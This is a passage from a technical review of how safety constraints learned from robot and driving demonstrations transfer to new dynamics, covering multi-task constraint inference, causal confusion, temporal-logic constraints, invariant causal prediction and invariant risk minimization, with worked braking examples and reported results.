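- In wall-following, it had to stay between 0.1 and 0.15 units from a curved wall, even where this meant moving away from the goal. The tests used 100 new curves.
- In wiping, it had to press on a curved surface with a force of at least 0.8 units. The tests used 100 new surfaces.

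The method had the lowest violation rate in all three tasks. Two of the other methods often reached the goal in wall-following and wiping, but mostly by breaking the constraint. In tray-carrying, the method's success rate reached 89.1%, and it beat the next best method by up to 72% with the two objects that were missing from the demonstrations.

Jang and colleagues attribute the other methods' failures to parts of the task that remained in their constraints. A separate test in 100 random environments supports this explanation, because the other methods' constraints had a high correlation with the true task reward, while Jang and colleagues' constraint had almost none. But a new object on the tray changes how the load responds to being moved, not the goal. A constraint with a built-in margin for the original bar would fail on the new objects too, so the tray results alone can't show that the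 remaining parts of the task caused the failures.

The split also depends on the designer's list of features. If the tray had to stay out of one section of the table, that rule would depend on the tray's position, which is a task feature. The rule could then end up in the task reward instead of the constraint. Even the 15-degree limit is causally grounded only because the researchers defined a violation that way for every object. If the harm is that something falls over, a tall glass needs a stricter limit than a flat plate.

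### Places the expert had no reason to visit

To stop a learner from forbidding places that the expert merely had no reason to visit, Kim and colleagues combine demonstrations of several tasks. Each task $i$ has its own known reward $r^i$ and its own multiplier $\lambda^i$, but all $K$ tasks share one constraint $c$:

$$\max_{c} \; \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K} \; \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big( \lambda^i \left[J(\pi^i, c) - J(\pi_E^i, c)\right] - \left[J(\pi^i, r^i) - J(\pi_E^i, r^i)\right] \Big)$$

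The first bracket is the learner's extra cost on task $i$ compared with the expert, and the second is its extra reward. Forbidding a corridor that one expert never used now has a price if another expert drove through it. The researchers tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Its walls were permeable, but passing through them cost 1 per step. Ten tasks combined different starting points and goals. On a map of 100 cells, 36 of them wall, the learned constraints looked like this:

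| How the researchers learned the constraint | Wall cells found | Open cells wrongly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| From one task | 36 of 36 | 15 of 64 |
| Separately from each of ten tasks, then averaged | 36 of 36 | 16 of 64 |
| Separately from each of ten tasks, keeping the strictest value | 36 of 36 | 33 of 64 |
| Jointly from all ten tasks | 36 of 36 | 0 of 64 |

The false walls from the single task would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging did not remove them, because most of the separate learners had the same gaps in their data. Kim and colleagues did not try intersecting the ten constraints, which would have reopened any cell that at least one constraint left open.

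In theory, recovering a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, so a grid of 25 cells with four actions would need 100. The experts must also be optimal, and the constraint must reduce the reward each of them earns. A weaker goal is to be nearly as safe as the experts on average, over new tasks of the same general kind. The number of tasks this requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Letting the constraint depend on fewer features leaves fewer candidates, so a designer with few tasks has a reason to limit the features.

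None of this removes safety margins, because the dynamics are the same in all ten tasks and experts who drive the same vehicle have the same braking distance.

### Demonstrators who want different things

Recordings of real people are seldom labelled with each person's goal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled demonstrations from people who have different preferences but share one set of forbidden states. The algorithm estimates which type of person produced each trajectory and fits a reward for each type. It then forbids the unvisited states whose removal makes the whole set of demonstrations noticeably more probable.

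In one test, one expert liked walking on grass and another liked rocks, while water was off limits to both. With ten trajectories from each, the algorithm correctly marked the water as off limits, but it also marked some ordinary cells that neither expert had crossed. Over 50 runs, an average of about 13% of the cells it marked were safe.

Using several people in this way removes individual habits, because a state that one person avoids and another visits can't end up forbidden, but habits they all share remain. Telling the types apart added little. With a single assumed type, the F1 score for forbidden cells was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for two types, and scores varied much more than that from run to run. The single-type version also had a mean squared error of 0.027 in the constraint, while two earlier methods had errors of 0.25 and 0.36 in the main comparison, so most of the improvement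 over those methods must come from something other than telling the types apart. The designer also has to specify the number of types in advance.

### By-products of the expert's own actions

Some features accompany the expert's behaviour because the behaviour causes them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example. A program learns to drive by copying a person's actions from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light reliably predicts braking, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. It then fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light isn't on yet. An identical program trained on images without the dashboard learns to brake for the pedestrian and drives well.

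*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the same case in terms of a hidden common cause. The hazard on the road makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. A program that does not detect the hazard finds only that the light and the braking occur together.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator. Policies given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than policies without them, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Predicting held-out demonstrations well is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right features, because those demonstrations contain the same misleading correlation.

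These experiments concern copied actions, but the same confusion could affect a learned constraint. In ICRL, the learner compares the expert with a policy that ignores the wall and doesn't brake. Near the wall, the expert's brake light is on and the other car's is off, so a classifier could separate them by the light alone. The constraint would then forbid being near a wall with the light off. A car could satisfy it by touching the pedal lightly without slowing down much, while a car that slowed down safely with its light off would violate it.

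To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one policy that worked with any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and favoured those that earned more reward. A simulated hopping robot with 14 inputs has 16,384 possible subsets. They avoided trying them all by estimating a separate score for each input, and found the right subset within tens of episodes. The method needs each input to describe one thing. When they scrambled the inputs of a simple car task so that each number mixed several quantities, the results got worse.

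Trying out constraints in this way would risk violations, so it should be done in a simulator. De Haan and colleagues also tested asking the expert what to do in selected states, which avoids that risk if the expert can answer from a recording. Asking the expert worked on two simple control tasks but not on Atari games.

The problem persists, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several examples: driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, robots misled by irrelevant objects, and general-purpose robot policies that link their actions to the camera angle and ignore instructions. It notes that nobody has shown that the specialised fixes for one of these cases work for another. In the case it analyses, the shortcut is an exact solution to the training problem, so more data of the same kind would not help.

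### Rules about the order of events

A feature can also be missing, as with the rule to avoid blue areas until reaching a green one. A cost on single states and actions can't express this rule, because blue areas would need one cost before the agent reaches a green area and another afterwards.

One extra bit, recording whether the robot has already reached green, would turn this back into a rule about states. ILCL, a method by Cho and colleagues, in effect finds such bits automatically. It writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". A genetic algorithm combines and mutates candidate formulas, keeping those that all the demonstrations satisfy and that rule out the most paths taken by earlier policies. ILCL then converts the best formula into a small memory, adds it to the state, and trains a new policy.

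In a task with red, blue and green areas, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until coming within 0.08 of green. One learned formula had the same structure, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. Of the test paths that satisfied the learned formula, 1.3% broke the true rule.

The same check helps explain ILCL's poor result with tilted holes, where its policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of episodes. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees. Among paths that satisfied one of the learned formulas for this task, only 11.2% broke the true rule. Many of the violations therefore probably occurred because the policies disobeyed the formula, not because the formula was wrong. Cho and colleagues blame their solver, which treats the formula as a soft constraint. They also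 expressed the peg's position and angle relative to the hole, so the formula keeps the same meaning when the hole tilts.

The designers still had to choose features. All the methods in the comparison received features related to the true constraint, so the results show how well each one finds a rule when it already has relevant features. The number of basic formulas to start from also grows quickly with the number of variables, from 860 with 10 variables to 4,004 with the 22 in the peg task. To save computation, the researchers started from formulas that used only some of the variables.

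### Hand-chosen features or raw states

Scobee and Sastry's learner can forbid individual states, individual actions, or features that the designer has named. If the designer names grass as a feature, the learner may need only a few detours around lawns to forbid all grass, including lawns the expert never came near. Without that feature, it has to forbid the lawns cell by cell, and the resulting list is useless on a new map.

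A good choice of features also saves data. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu gave their learner a single expert trajectory and a formula for the constraint with one unknown number. For a half-cheetah robot that must not go further back than −3, the learner found a limit of −2.98. It found the exact limit for a quadcopter and a close one for a simulated swimmer. But the right formula does not guarantee the right number. For the ant robot, the learner put the limit at −2.05 instead of −3, which would forbid almost a full unit of safe track. Another method, given the same formula and additional data, put it at −3.99, which would let the ant go almost a full unit too far.

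The researchers also replaced the formula with a neural network and tested it in four mazes. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.425 for the next best method. A network can represent obstacles of any shape, but it can also represent braking margins. The vehicle had momentum, and the researchers measured the overlap only at zero velocity, where such a margin would not show up.

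Raw states also make it harder to see what the learner has found. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* plots the learned cost against the feature that defined the true violation, without having told the learner which feature this was. This check is useful in a benchmark, but in a real application nobody may know which feature to plot.

Leaving out a feature can remove a safety margin or a genuine rule. In the wall example, if some drivers park half a metre from the wall and the constraint can depend only on distance, the learner can't forbid being 10 m away, because those drivers pass through that distance. It can forbid only the last half metre, so nearly all of the braking margin disappears. Restricting the constraint to distance is one way to follow Qadri and colleagues' suggestion of learning from features that don't depend on the dynamics, and it requires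 demonstrations in which someone approaches the wall slowly.

If a school replaces the wall, drivers must stay below 30 km/h within 100 m of it. Careful drivers pass the school at every distance, but slowly, so a constraint based on distance alone would forbid nothing and would not capture the speed limit. Drivers slow down as they approach either the wall or the school, so the recordings may look very similar, but speed is part of the violation only at the school.

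A designer can tell these two cases apart in the source environment by training a new policy under the distance-only constraint and comparing its reward with the expert's. At the wall, the policy has to brake about as early as the expert did or it would crash, so the two rewards should nearly match. At the school, the policy can save time by driving past at full speed, so it gets a higher reward than the expert. This higher reward suggests that the constraint is missing a feature.

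A surplus can also come from a habit or a mistake. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, the learned policies earned more reward than the experts and were just as safe. The designer should therefore ask the drivers why they slowed down before adding speed to the constraint.

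## Test whether the constraint's features hold across environments

A designer who has chosen features by hand can check the choice against data. A causally grounded feature should keep the same relation to violations when the road or the vehicle changes, and invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests this statistically. The test can reveal that a constraint depends on the dynamics of the source environment, but it needs examples of violations, which safe demonstrations don't contain.

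### How invariant causal prediction works

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with an outcome $Y$ and a list of candidate features $X$, recorded in several environments. They assume that some set of features $S^*$ determines the outcome in the same way everywhere:

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

The function $g$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ are the same in every environment $e$, and the noise is independent of the features in $S^*$. The features can vary freely between environments. For example, people may drive faster in one town than in another. In a structural causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy this assumption as long as no environment changes the rule for $Y$ itself.

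Nobody knows $S^*$ in advance, so ICP tries every possible set:

1. List all subsets of the candidate features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether the outcome depends on it in the same way in all environments. Reject the subset if the differences are too large to be chance, at a significance level $\alpha$ such as 5%.
3. Report the features that appear in every surviving subset. If no subset survives, report nothing.

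The reported set $\hat{S}$ then satisfies

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported feature is a true cause. A valid test keeps $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it does, no feature outside $S^*$ can appear in every subset the test keeps, so mistakes about the other subsets can't add a false cause.

The method has three main requirements:

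- The environments must differ in ways that affect the causes. With only one environment, the empty set passes and ICP reports nothing.
- No environment may act directly on the outcome.
- The candidate features must include the causes.

The researchers don't need to know how the environments differ, but they must not use the outcome, or anything it affects, to assign recordings to environments.

In simulations with 100 settings, ICP kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. ICP identified eight cause-and-effect pairs that the researchers could check against held-back data. Six were correct, whereas random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

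An effect of the outcome can predict it better than its causes do. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a yes-or-no outcome, one cause and one effect. A model that uses both features is more accurate, but only the model that uses the cause alone stays the same in both environments. Similarly, an inflated airbag is a good sign that a car has crashed, but how good depends on the car's sensors.

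A set of features can pass the test even if some of them are not causes. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that if the environments differ enough, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects. These sets can also include irrelevant features, so the smallest set that passes is the set of direct causes.

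### The braking car on three surfaces

This example extends the braking example and is not from any of the papers. Suppose researchers have recorded many cars approaching a wall on a dry road, a wet road and ice, and some drivers crashed through carelessness. Each surface is one environment, and the candidate features are distance and speed.

First, let the outcome be "has hit the wall". On every surface, a car at zero distance has hit the wall and a car 10 m away has not, so distance passes the test, both alone and together with speed. Speed alone fails because the share of cars at a given speed that have hit the wall differs between surfaces. The empty set fails because the overall crash rates differ. ICP reports distance, the only feature in both sets that pass.

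If the outcome is instead "will certainly hit the wall", distance and speed together fail the test. A car 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s can still stop on a dry road, but on a wet road or ice it is certain to crash. All the smaller sets fail too, so ICP returns no features. Adding grip, measured as the strongest possible braking $b$, makes the relation stable, because the condition for a certain crash, $d < v^2/(2b)$, is the same on every surface.

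The designer can use this test to diagnose a constraint. If the forbidden states match the failure set, distance alone should pass the test. If the relation becomes stable only when grip is added as a feature, the constraint depends on the dynamics, and the designer has to recalculate it for a new surface.

### Features that only identify the environment

If each surface has a single braking strength, the feature set that includes grip passes because the test has nothing to compare. The general version of the test by Peters and colleagues compares two environments only at feature values for which both have data, and a braking strength of 8 m/s² occurs only on the dry road. Grip alone would also pass, and so would the name of the street, so a constraint that forbids everything on one street could pass the test.

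The last step of ICP gives some protection because it reports only the features shared by every set that passes. Grip alone and the street name alone both pass, and they have no feature in common, so ICP reports nothing. But if a designer checks only whether the constraint's own features pass, the result is meaningless. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, leave the environment label out of the tested sets, but this doesn't remove other features that identify the environment just as well.

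The remedy is to let grip vary within each environment. Suppose the environments are two towns, and 80% of the recordings in the first come from dry roads, compared with 40% in the second, with the rest from ice. If drivers reach 40 m at 20 m/s equally often on both surfaces, 20% of these states are hopeless in the first town and 60% in the second. Distance and speed alone therefore fail the test. With grip included, the test compares dry roads with dry roads and ice with ice, and finds the same relation in both towns.

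| Features tested | "Has hit the wall", three surfaces | "Will certainly hit the wall", three surfaces | "Will certainly hit the wall", two towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Distance | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Distance and speed | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Grip | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | Fails |
| Distance, speed and grip | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | Passes |
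| Street name | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |

Grip alone fails in the last column only if the towns also differ in how fast or how close to the wall people drive. Patel's general condition is that a difference must appear across environments whenever a feature set leaves out a cause. This usually holds if each cause shifts separately from the others in some environment and the shift affects the outcome.

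The second part can fail when the outcome saturates. On ice, a car 40 m from the wall can't avoid hitting it at any speed above 12.6 m/s. If all the recorded cars at that distance were going faster than that, differences in their speed wouldn't affect the outcome, and a feature set without speed could pass the test. In Patel's simulations, the overlap between reported and true causes (where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.41 to 0.03 when the environments no longer met the condition. ICP then reported almost no causes, which is better than reporting the wrong ones.

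### Safe demonstrations contain no violations

ICP is hard to use on constraints mainly because the outcome never varies. Careful drivers never hit the wall, so the outcome is "no" in every recorded state on every surface. Every set of features, even the empty set, therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP identifies no features. The data also lacks the most informative states. Careful drivers don't go 20 m/s at 40 m from the wall on ice, so there is no recording of that state to compare with the dry road.

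The designer therefore has to get examples of violations from somewhere else. The options below have different biases because they produce their labels in different ways. There is no experiment here to rank them.

ICRL already uses a substitute label, which records whether a state comes from the expert or from the learner's unconstrained policy. But how often the expert visits a state depends on the dynamics. Suppose both visit a distance of 40 m at 20 m/s equally often on the dry road, so half of the recordings there come from the learner. On ice the expert never goes there, so all of the recordings come from the learner. Distance would fail the test with these labels, even though it fully defines the violation.

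These labels are more useful for checking a finished constraint. The designer can learn a separate constraint in each source environment and compare which states they forbid. If only one of the constraints for the dry road and for ice forbids the state at 40 m and 20 m/s, they probably encode the dynamics of their environments.

Where the constraints disagree is also informative. The 30 km/h limit applies within 100 m of the school, so the constraints should agree there. They should disagree just outside this zone, because a car at 20 m/s has to start braking 21 m before it on a dry road and 83 m before it on ice. Agreement doesn't prove that a state is a violation, though, because the three rules for the wall also overlap within the dry road's braking distance. Disagreement can also come from gaps in the demonstrations.

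A simulator can produce as many violations as the designer wants, with any mixture of surfaces. But someone has to program what counts as a violation, so this only works for known dangers. In the cartoon by Anwar and colleagues, for example, the simulator contained no lion. To label a crash as certain, the simulator also has to try the best possible escape. If it only brakes and never swerves, it will label some avoidable crashes as certain. And if the simulated tyres are wrong in the same way in every environment, the wrong features can pass the test.

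The learner can also generate counterfactuals, which are paths the expert could have taken but did not, as Zhang, Chou and Chiu do when training a constraint. Labelling the more rewarding ones as violations assumes that the expert was close to optimal and that the known reward is complete. If every driver avoids a street out of habit, driving there will look like a violation in all the environments, and the test won't catch the mistake. A label for a whole path also doesn't show which of its states violated the constraint.

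Incident records contain real violations, including kinds that nobody thought to simulate, but reporting varies. If the police record 90% of crashes in one town and 50% in another, the same distance, speed and grip will lead to a *recorded* crash 1.8 times as often in the first town, so even the true causes would fail the test. Crashes must also be compared with ordinary driving. If all the crashes come from one database and all the safe driving from another, treating the databases as two environments breaks the rule that the division must not depend on the outcome.

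A simulator is probably the best choice for a known physical danger, because the designer can define the outcome directly and vary grip within each environment. Incident records can then reveal dangers the simulator leaves out.

### Carrying ICP over to sequences of decisions

ICP examines one outcome at a time, but an agent has to know which features matter for everything that happens later. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) addresses this for a family of environments called a block MDP. The environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and reward, and differ only in their observations, for example because a robot's camera is mounted in a different place. Each observation must still reveal the hidden state that produced it.

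Their Theorem 1 identifies the features the agent needs. It starts with the variables that directly determine the reward, adds the variables that influence those, and continues until there are no more to add. The agent can ignore everything else in every environment of the family. Any two observations that agree on these variables have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the variables' next values. In CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting future rewards also requires knowing how fast both are changing.

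The same reasoning applies to a violation. Distance is enough to describe the failure set, but describing the inevitable-failure set also requires the violation's indirect causes, such as speed and grip.

But the theorem assumes that environments differ only in variables that do not influence the reward, even indirectly. It therefore covers a change in the colour of the road, but not the change in grip when a car moves from tarmac to ice. Zhang and colleagues explain that without this assumption ICP would still find the right variables, but the same values of those variables could lead to different futures in different environments.

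The researchers developed two algorithms. The first runs ICP on the reward, then on each cause it finds, until no new variables appear. It divides $\alpha$ by the number of variables to allow for the repeated tests. It assumes linear relations. The number of subsets to test doubles with each extra variable, so each run of ICP has over a million with 20 variables. In a simple system with three variables, the algorithm correctly dropped one that was only a by-product of another. Predictions from the remaining two stayed accurate when the researchers set the by-product to new values, while the errors of an ordinary regression on all three grew without limit.

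The second algorithm trains a neural network to separate the features that all environments share from those specific to one environment. A classifier tries to guess the environment from the shared features, and the training penalises the network when the classifier succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, training in two environments each time:

- With new background colours, it predicted a running robot's movements more accurately than the alternatives, including IRM, a related training penalty.
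- With a new camera angle, its error in predicting an expert's actions grew more slowly than the alternatives' errors.
- In a CartPole task, the researchers added a label for the environment and a misleading input, which was a state variable multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. The gap between training and test performance was much smaller than with the alternatives.

The robots moved the same way in training and testing, so these results show that the method can ignore irrelevant inputs, but not that it can handle new dynamics. The classifier could even make a learned constraint worse. Grip helps identify the surface, so training would tend to remove it from the shared features, even though deciding when a car should brake depends on it.

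*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which reviews later research, describes an extension to imitation learning and a method that repeatedly searches for invariant subsets of variables. It also lists several algorithms that handle a change in part of the causal mechanism, such as a different strength of gravity, which is closer to what a transferred constraint needs. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm on three versions of CartPole with different physics and an added spurious feature. The algorithm closed at least 99.8% of the performance gap, but it ignores spurious features by construction, so the result shows the benefit of removing such a feature more than how to find one.

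### Low power, hidden causes and too few environments

ICP rarely reports a false cause, but it often misses true ones. In simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the average overlap between the reported and true causes reached about a third for an outcome with one cause and about a tenth for an outcome with three. "Will certainly hit the wall" is an outcome with three causes. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) also notes that ICP can have limited power at moderate sample sizes.

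Patel tested how much a larger sample helps, using 1,000 candidate features, four true causes and five environments. With a sample size of 250, the smallest surviving set was never exactly right. With 2,000, it was exactly right in three of eight runs.

The guarantee can fail if the test uses the wrong kind of statistical model. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct an example in which a linear test rejects the true cause and accepts a set that includes an effect of the outcome. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a linear test could easily go wrong on the braking car too. Even a more flexible test needs further assumptions when features are continuous, as distance and speed are. Kook and colleagues point out that without such assumptions, no test can be both valid and useful.

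Large differences between environments make the causes easier to identify in theory, but can make the test less reliable. Kook and colleagues' test for yes-or-no outcomes predicts both the outcome and the environment from the same features, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. In Patel's comparison, a related test rejected the true causes in at least 97% of runs, when it should have rejected them in only 5%. The environment could be predicted almost perfectly from the features, as a surface can be from grip when each surface has its own braking strength. Patel chose a different test, which wrongly rejected the true causes in 6% to 9% of runs.

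Hidden causes can also break ICP's assumptions. If nobody measures grip, a change of surface affects the outcome directly, which violates them. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) explains that hidden variables can destroy the invariance ICP relies on. Peters and colleagues argue that every set of features then usually fails the test, so ICP returns nothing. A designer who gets this result should look for a missing feature before concluding that the constraint can't transfer.

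An empty report can also mean that two features are nearly interchangeable. Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for causes of national birth rates, using continents as environments. Some surviving sets contained infant mortality and others contained under-five mortality, so no feature appeared in all of them. But every surviving set contained at least one of the two, which suggests that at least one is a cause. The researchers call such a group a defining set. In a car, the speedometer reading and the wheels' rotation rate could form a defining set, and the designer could then choose whichever feature will stay reliable in the target environment.

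ICP's guarantee also limits only the risk of including a false cause, which helps to avoid spurious constraints. It does not limit the risk of leaving out a true cause, and a constraint that leaves out speed or grip could let the car crash. The reported features are therefore a good minimum, but the designer should build the constraint from an entire set that passed the test and drop a feature only if there is a reason to think it irrelevant.

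## Train the constraint to withstand changed dynamics

ICP needs a short list of named features, which a neural network that reads camera images or dozens of joint angles doesn't have. To find stable relations in such a network, researchers penalise it during training for using features whose meaning changes from one environment to the next. A designer can also avoid the search for stable features by training the agent against the worst dynamics it might meet, or by adjusting the constraint in the new environment with a few fresh demonstrations.

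### A penalty for features that change their meaning

Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. IRM splits a model into a representation $\varphi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a predictor $w$, which turns the features into an answer. It minimises the total error over all training environments, but accepts a representation only if the same predictor is the best possible one in each of them:

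$$\min_{\varphi, w} \sum_{e} L^e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} L^e(\bar{w} \circ \varphi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

Here $L^e$ is the error in environment $e$. Solving this exactly would require a new search for the best predictor every time the representation changes. The practical version fixes the predictor at the number 1 and adds a penalty of strength $\kappa$:

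$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e} \left( L^e(\varphi) + \kappa \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} L^e(w \cdot \varphi) \right\|^2 \right)$$

Multiplying an output by 1 leaves it unchanged, but the gradient with respect to that multiplier shows whether a slightly different value would have reduced the error. Suppose a feature is a strong sign of danger in one town and a weak one in another. A multiplier above 1 would reduce the error in the first town, and a multiplier below 1 would reduce it in the second, so both towns add to the penalty. A feature that means the same in both towns adds nothing to it.

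### How pooled demonstrations mislead a learner

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applied this penalty to IRL. The paper starts from the common practice of pooling all demonstrations into one dataset labeled "expert". If most of the demonstrations come from people who like a particular route, being on that route becomes a sign of expertise. The learned reward function then rewards an agent for being there, even in an environment where the route leads nowhere.

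Leaving out the actions can have a similar effect. The next state depends on both the action and the circumstances in which the expert took it. A learner given only states can't separate the two, so it may link the label to circumstances that have nothing to do with good behaviour. This could also affect constraints, since many depend only on states.

Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore keep the demonstrations in separate groups. The groups can differ in their dynamics, their starting states or the experts' preferences, but the experiments vary only the experts. When experts choose each trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the penalty for a group $e$ has a simple form:

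$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations in } e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learned reward}}[\varphi(\xi)] \right\|^2$$

Training compares the average features of each group's demonstrations with the averages that the learned reward would produce. No single reward can match the averages of three groups that take different routes, so training favours features on which the groups agree, such as progress towards the goal.

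To use this formula on groups with different dynamics, a learner would have to calculate the second average separately under each environment's dynamics. Drivers who want the same things will still spend more time at low speed on ice than on a dry road, so without separate averages, the penalty would discourage the learner from using speed at all.

The researchers first tested the invariance penalty on a small grid, where experts took three paths from one corner to the opposite corner. Most of the recordings followed a single path, and at most three followed the rarest. Without the penalty, the learned reward overfitted to the recorded paths, and a standard penalty on large weights did not prevent this. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflected all three paths. On another grid, five groups of experts all moved to the right, and only the invariance penalty recovered a reward that increased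 to the right. This evidence is visual, and the researchers did not change the dynamics of either grid.

### Rewards tested on altered robots

The larger experiments did change the dynamics. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards for five simulated robots from ten trajectories each, and made the experts differ by adding random noise to about 30% of their actions. They then altered the robots' body mass, joint range, motor range or ground friction, and trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards.

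The table gives the true reward these policies earned with AIRL, a widely used IRL algorithm, after body mass changed. The comparison includes a smoothness penalty, which stops the learned reward from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

| Robot | Expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
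| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The researchers repeated this with two other IRL algorithms and the other three alterations. The invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of the 60 comparisons. With AIRL, the smoothness penalty did marginally better on the hopper when its mass or the friction changed. With GAIL, it did clearly better on the half-cheetah when the friction changed, averaging 4,795 against 4,037. The other two exceptions were on the ant with MEIRL, where none of the learned rewards got the robot to move. The invariance penalty also helped a simulated lunar lander cope with changes in gravity, wind and turbulence.

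These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate what a designer would gain. The walker and the hopper needed some kind of penalty, but ordinary smoothing was enough to bring them close to the expert's level. Results also often varied widely between runs. On Ant, the standard deviation was 935 with the invariance penalty and 1,583 with smoothing. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the best ones for each robot. A designer who has to learn a reward because nobody can write it down has no true reward to use in choosing the strength, and the researchers call tuning the method's main limitation.

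A more basic problem is that the penalty could remove only quirks that differed between experts. They all controlled the same robot under the same dynamics, so the penalty could not remove a safety margin they all shared, such as braking distance.

### The same penalty for a constraint

Nobody appears to have applied IRM to a learned constraint, but the penalty is easy to write out. Let a network give each state a number $f(s)$, which is large for states it considers forbidden. The function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$ turns this into a probability that the state comes from the learner's unconstrained policy and not from the expert. The error in environment $e$ is then

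$$L^e = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert},e}\left[\log(1 - \sigma(f))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner},e}\left[\log \sigma(f)\right].$$

Replacing $f$ with $w f$ and taking the derivative at $w = 1$ gives

$$g_e = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert},e}\left[\sigma(f)\, f\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner},e}\left[(1 - \sigma(f))\, f\right],$$

and the training minimises the sum of $L^e + \kappa\, g_e^2$ over all environments. Each environment needs its own learner policy, trained under that environment's dynamics. Otherwise the network could tell the expert from the learner by the grip of the road. The recordings also have to stay separate, whereas the constraint learner of Kim and colleagues works with the combined data from all tasks.

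The braking example shows what the penalty would do in the state 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, given equally many recordings from a dry road and from ice. As before, half of the dry-road recordings and all of the ice recordings come from the learner. A network trained on the pooled recordings gives the state a probability of 75%, which corresponds to $f \approx 1.1$. That is too high for the dry road and too low for ice, so each recording contributes about $+0.27$ to $g_e$ on the dry road and $-0.27$ on ice. No value of $f$ fits both surfaces, and the contributions disappear only at $f = 0$, where the probability is 50% and the network no longer classifies the state either way.

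By contrast, the expert avoids touching the wall on both road surfaces, so a large $f$ is right on both and the penalty does not change it. A strong penalty would therefore push the constraint towards the states that the expert avoids under all the dynamics. This is roughly the intersection of the separate constraints, so it has the same limit: the 25 m dry-road rule remains.

It may not get that far, because $g_e$ is an average over all states and errors can cancel. For example, the expert might avoid a second state on the dry road but visit it on ice, the opposite of the first state. If the network gives the second state 75% too, its contributions cancel those of the first. Both values of $g_e$ are then zero, although the network is wrong about both states on both surfaces.

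### The case against IRM

This kind of cancellation is one way to understand an early criticism of IRM. Each environment adds only one condition to the practical version, while a network has thousands of parameters it can adjust to meet those conditions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, in a linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. With fewer environments, IRM can prefer a predictor that relies on the spurious features. They also constructed nonlinear cases in which a near-perfect solution to the penalised problem does no better than ordinary training once the target differs enough from the sources.

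In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, compared it with other specialised methods on several image datasets. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of these methods.

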